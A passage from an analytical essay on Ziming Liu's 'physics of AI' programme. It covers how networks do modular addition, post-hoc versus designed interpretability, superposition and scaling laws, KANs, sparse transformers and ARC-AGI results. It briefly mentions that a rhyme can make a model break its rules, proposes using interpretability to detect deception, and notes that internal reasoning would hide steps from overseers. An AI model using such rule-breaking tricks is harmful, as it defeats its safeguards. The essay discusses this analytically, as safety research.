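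The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 6 and 12, but the two pairs have different answers. The numbers in the experiments wrapped at 59, which is odd, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. Networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

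Both algorithms put the numbers on circles, so finding a circle doesn't show which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore introduced two measurements. The first compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses were 99% similar in their typical Pizza network and 33% in their typical Clock network. The second runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

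Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the network used attention, the part of a transformer that sets how strongly each input affects the others. Networks with strong attention mostly became Clocks and networks with weak attention mostly became Pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. This is the kind of result Liu wants, because it describes which networks learn which algorithm instead of explaining only one network. But about two-thirds of the one-layer networks that solved the task didn't have clean circles, and the paper left most of those unexplained.

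Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and looked at whole groups of neurons together. In both networks, the first layer had the disc shape expected of a Pizza. They found nearly the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

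Some of this disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, accepts that Clocks and Pizzas have "low level differences" but argues that they share a more abstract method. The stronger claim that true Clocks don't occur conflicts directly with Zhong and colleagues' account.

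### How Liu's programme differs from interpretability

*The Clock and the Pizza* is a work of mechanistic interpretability, so that field overlaps with the physics of AI. In *What's the difference*, Liu contrasts his programme with interpretability as usually understood. Some see interpretability as pleasant but useless storytelling, and others as rigorous but useless mathematics. It is often unclear whether a study has found a cause or only a correlation, and nobody has settled when an explanation is complete. Liu wants to start by carefully recording what happens, preferably in the smallest networks, and gradually connect observations of single neurons to the behaviour of whole networks.

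Not all of these complaints apply to mechanistic interpretability. Liu says that it aims to avoid confusing correlation with cause, and in *Physics of AI* he calls it "closely related" to one half of his programme, which covers phenomena like those in biology, such as the appearance of a particular algorithm during training. The other half covers phenomena that depend less on the data, such as statistical patterns in the weights. Liu would happily call all of this interpretability if the community widened the term.

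Liu usually trains many small networks under different conditions to see what changes. In most post-hoc work on language models, researchers instead study how one finished model produces its answers.

### The case for interpreting finished models

Post-hoc interpretation has the great advantage of applying to the models people actually use. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call it "imperative" to understand how networks reach their decisions as people start to use them where mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers can study such a model as it is, without retraining it with a penalty, as in BIMT, or replacing it with a KAN, so nobody has to accept a less capable model to get an interpretable one.

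One objection is that safety depends on the details that physicists like to average away. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* notes that a one-sentence rhyme can sometimes get a model to break its rules. An explanation that condenses millions of parameters into a single number would be "blind to the event we need to prevent". This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a few general laws will be enough to make AI safe. It is less serious for Liu, who wants to study networks at several levels, although he hasn't shown how to get from his toy models to a failure of this kind.

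Anthropic's circuit tracing is a prominent attempt to find such details. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model now well behind the best. The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognizable concept. They could then draw a diagram of which features influenced which others for a given prompt.

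In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and the diagram showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with California ones inside the original model, which then answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the explanation because it correctly predicted the effect of an intervention, which the "majority vote" explanation of Liu's BIMT network had failed to do. But the researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each diagram covers a single prompt.

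*Interpretability through two lenses* also objects that the method adds complexity, because researchers must attach extra networks to the model, interpret millions of features, and deal with an astronomical number of possible feature combinations. It acknowledges that this line of work has helped to locate bugs and sources of hallucinations, and that engineers can adjust features to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make it talk like a pirate.

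Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, has become less ambitious. Earlier in 2025, the team had found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal signals detected harmful requests better than the feature-based tools it had been developing. In December, it announced a move from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to a "pragmatic" approach: choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on tasks with a checkable result, and trying simple methods first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split across the field, between an ambitious camp seeking a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp seeking targeted interventions. Liu's advice to use the physics of AI "when it works" is similar in some ways to the pragmatic camp's approach, but he still expects deeper understanding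 to prove useful eventually.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are closer to Liu than to either camp, and one of them, Eric Michaud, co-wrote *Omnigrok*. They argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is already emerging, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics". It would predict broad averages instead of tracing individual circuits. One existing result is that doubling both the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of examples per step, while taking half as many steps, often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

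They are more optimistic than Liu about how far the field has come. He thinks it is still at Tycho's stage, while they list scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws as examples of simple empirical rules. They also ask for more than Liu does. They want calculations from first principles, whereas he is often satisfied with a qualitative insight and a clear mental picture.

A more important difference is that Simon and colleagues expect the eventual theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", although they too use simplified settings that they can solve exactly. Many of Liu's toy models are small and handcrafted. If Simon and colleagues are right, some of the phenomena in his catalogue will be peculiar to small networks, and the catalogue alone won't show which ones.

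They also expect the two fields to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal signals. A theory of training could explain when this is true. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists phenomena to explain, as it did with the circles in modular addition.

### What would favour each approach

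The two approaches differ in what they are used to predict. Liu wants to know what will happen if the training changes, which is most useful to a developer planning the next model. Researchers use circuit tracing to work out what an existing model is doing with a particular prompt, which matters more to someone deciding whether to release it. Liu's test of understanding works for both, since either kind of explanation should predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

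The best evidence for the physics of AI would be a rule, like the one for grokking, that predicted before a large model was trained when some ability or fault would appear. The rule for grokking hasn't done this, and Liu and his co-authors wrote in *Omnigrok* that they had not yet seen clear signs of grokking in large language models. Post-hoc interpretation would be most convincing if researchers examined a finished model and correctly predicted a dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. Their method would also have to do better than a simple classifier, which DeepMind's feature-based tools failed to do.

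## Do results from small networks matter for large ones?

Most of the evidence for Liu's case comes from networks that an ordinary computer can train, while the AI systems people worry about have billions of weights. Researchers who prefer scaling can make three complaints about this, and Liu could be right about one and wrong about the others. Findings from small networks may not hold in large ones, or may have different causes there. Interpretable designs may need too much computation or perform too badly at scale. And general methods given more computation may outperform built-in structure anyway.

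### Expand, shrink or transform

In the post where he defines toy models, Liu gives a strong version of the critics' complaint about findings. They object that what works in a toy model may not work in a real one, and that if it does, it may work "for entirely different reasons". The second objection is harder to answer, because even if both models gave the same result, the reasons could still differ.

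Liu also gives a cautionary example in *AI4AI Needs Its Own "World Model"* (2026). A friend in computer vision insisted that a certain training trick always helped. Liu guessed that it might hurt in language tasks, and it did when the friend tried it. Liu concluded that many rules of thumb in AI hold only for the kind of data they were discovered on.

In *What's the difference*, Liu replies to the critics that an effect can expand, shrink or transform as networks grow. An effect that expands becomes more pronounced, and one that transforms becomes a different effect with the same underlying cause. The critics have shrinkage in mind, while Liu bets on expansion and transformation. He says that if every effect turned out to shrink, he would "more firmly side with the scaling camp".

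This is a concession, but allowing for transformation makes the bet hard to disprove. Almost any fault in a large model could count as a transformed version of something in a small one, unless someone traces how one became the other.

To trace a difference between a toy model and a real one, Liu uses interpolation, changing one feature at a time to turn either model into the other. If the two models behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and the researcher can find out which. In one of his examples, a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) showed an intriguing effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect in a small MLP trained on points in a plane, but the measurement that worked there did not carry over to the diffusion model, so it was unclear whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping the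 full network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class, because comparing that with the original isolates the influence of the data. He doesn't report the result.

The last steps of such a path are expensive. Liu accepts that universities can't afford to train the largest models, and asks companies to release theirs, or at least to describe what they observe in them. He adds that academics first have to find out what is worth observing.

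### A toy model that reaches 70 billion parameters

The best evidence for Ziming Liu on this point is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), on which Yizhou Liu is the first author and he is the second. The three wanted to explain why a language model's loss falls so regularly as the model grows, a pattern called a scaling law.

A language model has to represent each of more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) as a list of at most a few thousand numbers. The length of each list is the model's width, m. The model could give the m most common tokens directions that don't overlap and ignore the rest, or it could give every token a direction and let the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

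The toy model leaves out everything else. Its input x is a list of n features, mostly zeros, with some features turning up more often than others. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and tries to recover it:

h = Wᵀx,  y = ReLU(Wh + b),  loss = average of ‖y − x‖²

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and each row of W is one feature's direction. The researchers controlled superposition with weight decay. Ordinary decay wiped out the rows for rare features. Reversing it, so that rows grew towards length one, made the network represent every feature.

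With little superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features and depends on how common they are. If the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and α is above 1, the loss ideally falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by only about 13%. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between features. Directions packed into m dimensions have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This 1/m scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies, until common features dominated too heavily.

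The researchers then examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating tokens as the features. The squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with

loss = C/m^a + a part that doesn't depend on size

and got a = 0.91 ± 0.04, where the toy model predicts 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06. This is close, although 0.91 misses the prediction by more than twice its stated error.

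The exponent alone doesn't show whether it works for the same reason. In a 2024 toy model that Ziming Liu co-wrote, loss also falls as one over width, but there the cause is that many parts of the network do the same job and their independent noise averages out. The measured overlaps are better evidence because they test the proposed cause and not just its result.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model has no transformer layers and that real models usually get deeper as they get wider, so depth may account for part of the fit. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. The result is also about average error, so it doesn't predict which abilities or faults a larger model will have.

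Still, this toy result held up at larger scale. It is awkward, however, for Liu's other goal of building interpretable networks. The paper suggests that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. But superposition is a leading explanation of why neurons are so hard to interpret, because it lets each neuron take part in many unrelated concepts. If that explanation is right, efficient models will tend to be hard to interpret.

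### KANs inside language models

KANs are hard to scale up, even before anyone tries to interpret them. *MetaCluster* (2025) attributes their absence from large modern models to the memory needed to store their many curves.

The most careful test in language so far is *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026), which replaced the MLP layers inside transformers with several kinds of KAN layer. Alves and Vicente trained each main design ten times at about 14 million parameters, then checked which sentence in each of 59,875 pairs the model assigned a higher probability. Two KAN variants and two MLP variants all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%. One of the KAN layers ran 5.5 times slower than the MLP layer on an Nvidia graphics chip, though it needed almost the same amount of arithmetic.

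KANs did worse in larger tests. At the size of the smallest GPT-2, a variant with a tiny MLP on each connection reached a perplexity of 20.96, against 16.58 for the ordinary design. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 286 million parameters, another variant stayed behind a standard MLP even after the researchers stabilized its training. These were single runs, so they don't rule out a better KAN. Even the 286-million-parameter model is only about a six-hundredth of the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

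KAN layers have done better in vision. According to Alves and Vicente, the Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer got strong results on a standard image test at matched size and computation. It did so by sharing each curve among a group of inputs, which loses much of the interpretability that made KANs attractive.

The researchers' findings about readability matter more for Liu's argument. They reconstructed all 884,736 curves in the KAN layers of a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on conversations with a fictional fish. Liu's worked examples depend on pruning away most of a network, but only 0.4% of these curves were inactive. The researchers could remove 20–25% of the curves with almost no loss of accuracy, which leaves more than 660,000 to read. An ordinary MLP tolerated about as much pruning. When each curve had two pieces, the coarsest setting, simple formulas closely fitted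 97% of the most active curves. With five pieces, that fell to 18.7%, though the model's overall loss was similar.

Researchers can see, list and measure every curve, which is useful, but nobody will understand a language model by looking at 660,000 plots.

### Sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got further with a design more like BIMT. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. BIMT penalizes connections according to their length, whereas this method limits how many there are.

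They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

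A circuit for nested lists is better evidence, because it let the researchers predict a failure. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Liu hopes readable networks will let people predict mistakes in networks that nobody can read, as the researchers did here.

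Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's weights are scattered. Better software would help, but the researchers consider it "infeasible" to train interpretable frontier models this way. Larger models had a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also chose the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

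The researchers suggest a compromise between designing a readable model and interpreting an ordinary one after training. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal signals. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They propose using bridges only for narrow behaviours that matter, such as deception, which would avoid the work of understanding everything.

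Follow-ups in 2026 have improved the evidence without getting much closer to the frontier:

- Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited how many neurons fire instead of how many weights survive. In each layer, 8 of 8,192 neurons respond at a time. A language model given descriptions of these neurons predicted when they would fire with 87% accuracy, against 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A wider layer made up for the lost ability fairly cheaply. But the model has five layers and learned only from simple children's stories.
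- *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights make sense one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. One of its test models was OpenAI's sparse coding model, so this is progress in reading such models and not in building bigger ones.
- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still puts the difficulty at tens of millions of nonzero weights, the same level as a year earlier.

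The complaint about cost therefore holds for now. Sparse transformers weaken one version of it, because they show that networks that don't learn formulas can also have readable circuits.

### Structure against scale

The broadest complaint comes from "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued that general methods that exploit more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives examples. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of rules, which left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Decades later, AlphaZero beat the leading chess program without studying any human games. A follower of Sutton could say that KANs also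 build in a human idea about what the answer should look like.

Liu answers in his December 2025 essay *Achieving AGI Intelligently* that he has never doubted that scale alone could reach artificial general intelligence if energy and data were unlimited. But both are limited, and he thinks scaling handles unfamiliar problems only by adding data until nothing is unfamiliar, which he calls "robust, but inefficient".

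Liu argues that structure makes compression possible. Describing a snowflake point by point takes an enormous list, but describing it as a repeating pattern takes very little. He calls his position structuralism. By structure he means general assumptions, such as that complicated things are built from simpler ones or that what happens next depends mostly on the recent past, rather than hand-written symbols. Sutton's criticism therefore applies less to Liu than to the people who wrote medical rulebooks, and Liu cites Sutton's own emphasis on abstraction in support.

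Liu is too generous when he rates structuralist AI, the approach he favors, "good" at all three of his task types: physics-like tasks with exact formulas, chemistry-like tasks with approximate structure, and biology-like tasks with mostly statistical patterns. KANs, his main example, have a good record on formulas, but in the language tests they had no consistent advantage and ran slower.

Liu argues that correct physical structure does not "reliably emerge from scale alone", citing an experiment on planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers did not naturally learn a Newtonian model of the motion. The article "Transformer" describes a similar case, in which a transformer gave almost flawless driving directions for New York City although its internal map was full of impossible routes. But the same article mentions a small GPT that learned the board of Othello from lists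 of moves alone, so structure does sometimes emerge. Liu's claim is reasonable as a warning, but as a prediction about much larger models it relies on the same extrapolation from small to large that his critics object to.

### The bet in 2026

At the end of the essay, Liu wrote that current AI has its structure outside the model, in written reasoning steps and in the software that turns models into agents. He bet that the next wave of progress would come from structure inside the model, without training on written reasoning, and said that 2026 was the time to work on something different.

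The approach Liu was betting against did very well that year. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which Liu uses as an example of structure on the outside. The publication Transformer also reported little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

That counts against any suggestion that scaling was about to run short of energy and data, though Liu didn't say when this would happen. It doesn't show that size alone produced the progress. Most of the knowledge in models still comes from pretraining on data that people selected, mostly text, but Transformer credits much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to a later stage, in which models are trained on tasks with checkable answers. This training is more than an increase in model size, but it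 doesn't build structure into the network.

Models improved even faster at abstraction, which Liu had called a central bottleneck. He illustrated it with ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles and games. In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, players must work out both the rules and the goal. Early in the model year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 62.7% for Astra when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning between moves. In one such setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

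The result shows that language models can handle this kind of abstraction. Liu had claimed only that abstraction was a bottleneck and that structure would help, not that language models couldn't do it. He can cite Astra's play as support, since it wrote compact symbolic notes on the objects and rules of each game. But as far as the published results show, Astra didn't need a special architecture to write them. ARC Prize says the result doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games are small and fully predictable.

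Explicit structure did help in *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Tsinghua. Their system has a language model write down a game's rules as code, simplify them, and prove theorems about them in the proof-checking language Lean. The team made two levels impossible by setting the move limit just below the minimum needed to solve them. Their system proved this in all six runs, while Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with coding tools, produced no proofs in twelve runs. On one level, Astra put the minimum at 22 moves when it was 19. The system's proofs apply to the real game only if the learned rules are correct, and two of its six first attempts also put the minimum too high. Pan and colleagues make a good case for structure that people can inspect, although they built that structure around an ordinary language model rather than inside it.

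None of these results settles the part of Liu's bet about doing without training on written reasoning. Models might come to reason internally just because ordinary training improves. Liu could then claim a partial win, because his definition of internal structure includes structure that emerges during training. But the claim would be awkward, because he also compared waiting for structure to emerge with praying to gods, and the ability alone wouldn't show any tidy structure behind it. For safety, this would be the worse way to get internal reasoning, because an overseer would lose the written steps without gaining a readable network.

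Liu's plans have moved somewhat towards Sutton's view. In his post on AI research, he says designing toy models one at a time is far too slow. He is exploring an agent that picks toy models at random, runs the experiments and flags anything interesting, while he interprets the results and suggests where to look next. The experiments would also provide synthetic training data for an AI that predicts how training will go, much as robots can learn from simulations. He admits that such data "may not be realistic". Running thousands of small experiments won't fix that unless somebody also checks the predictions on large models.
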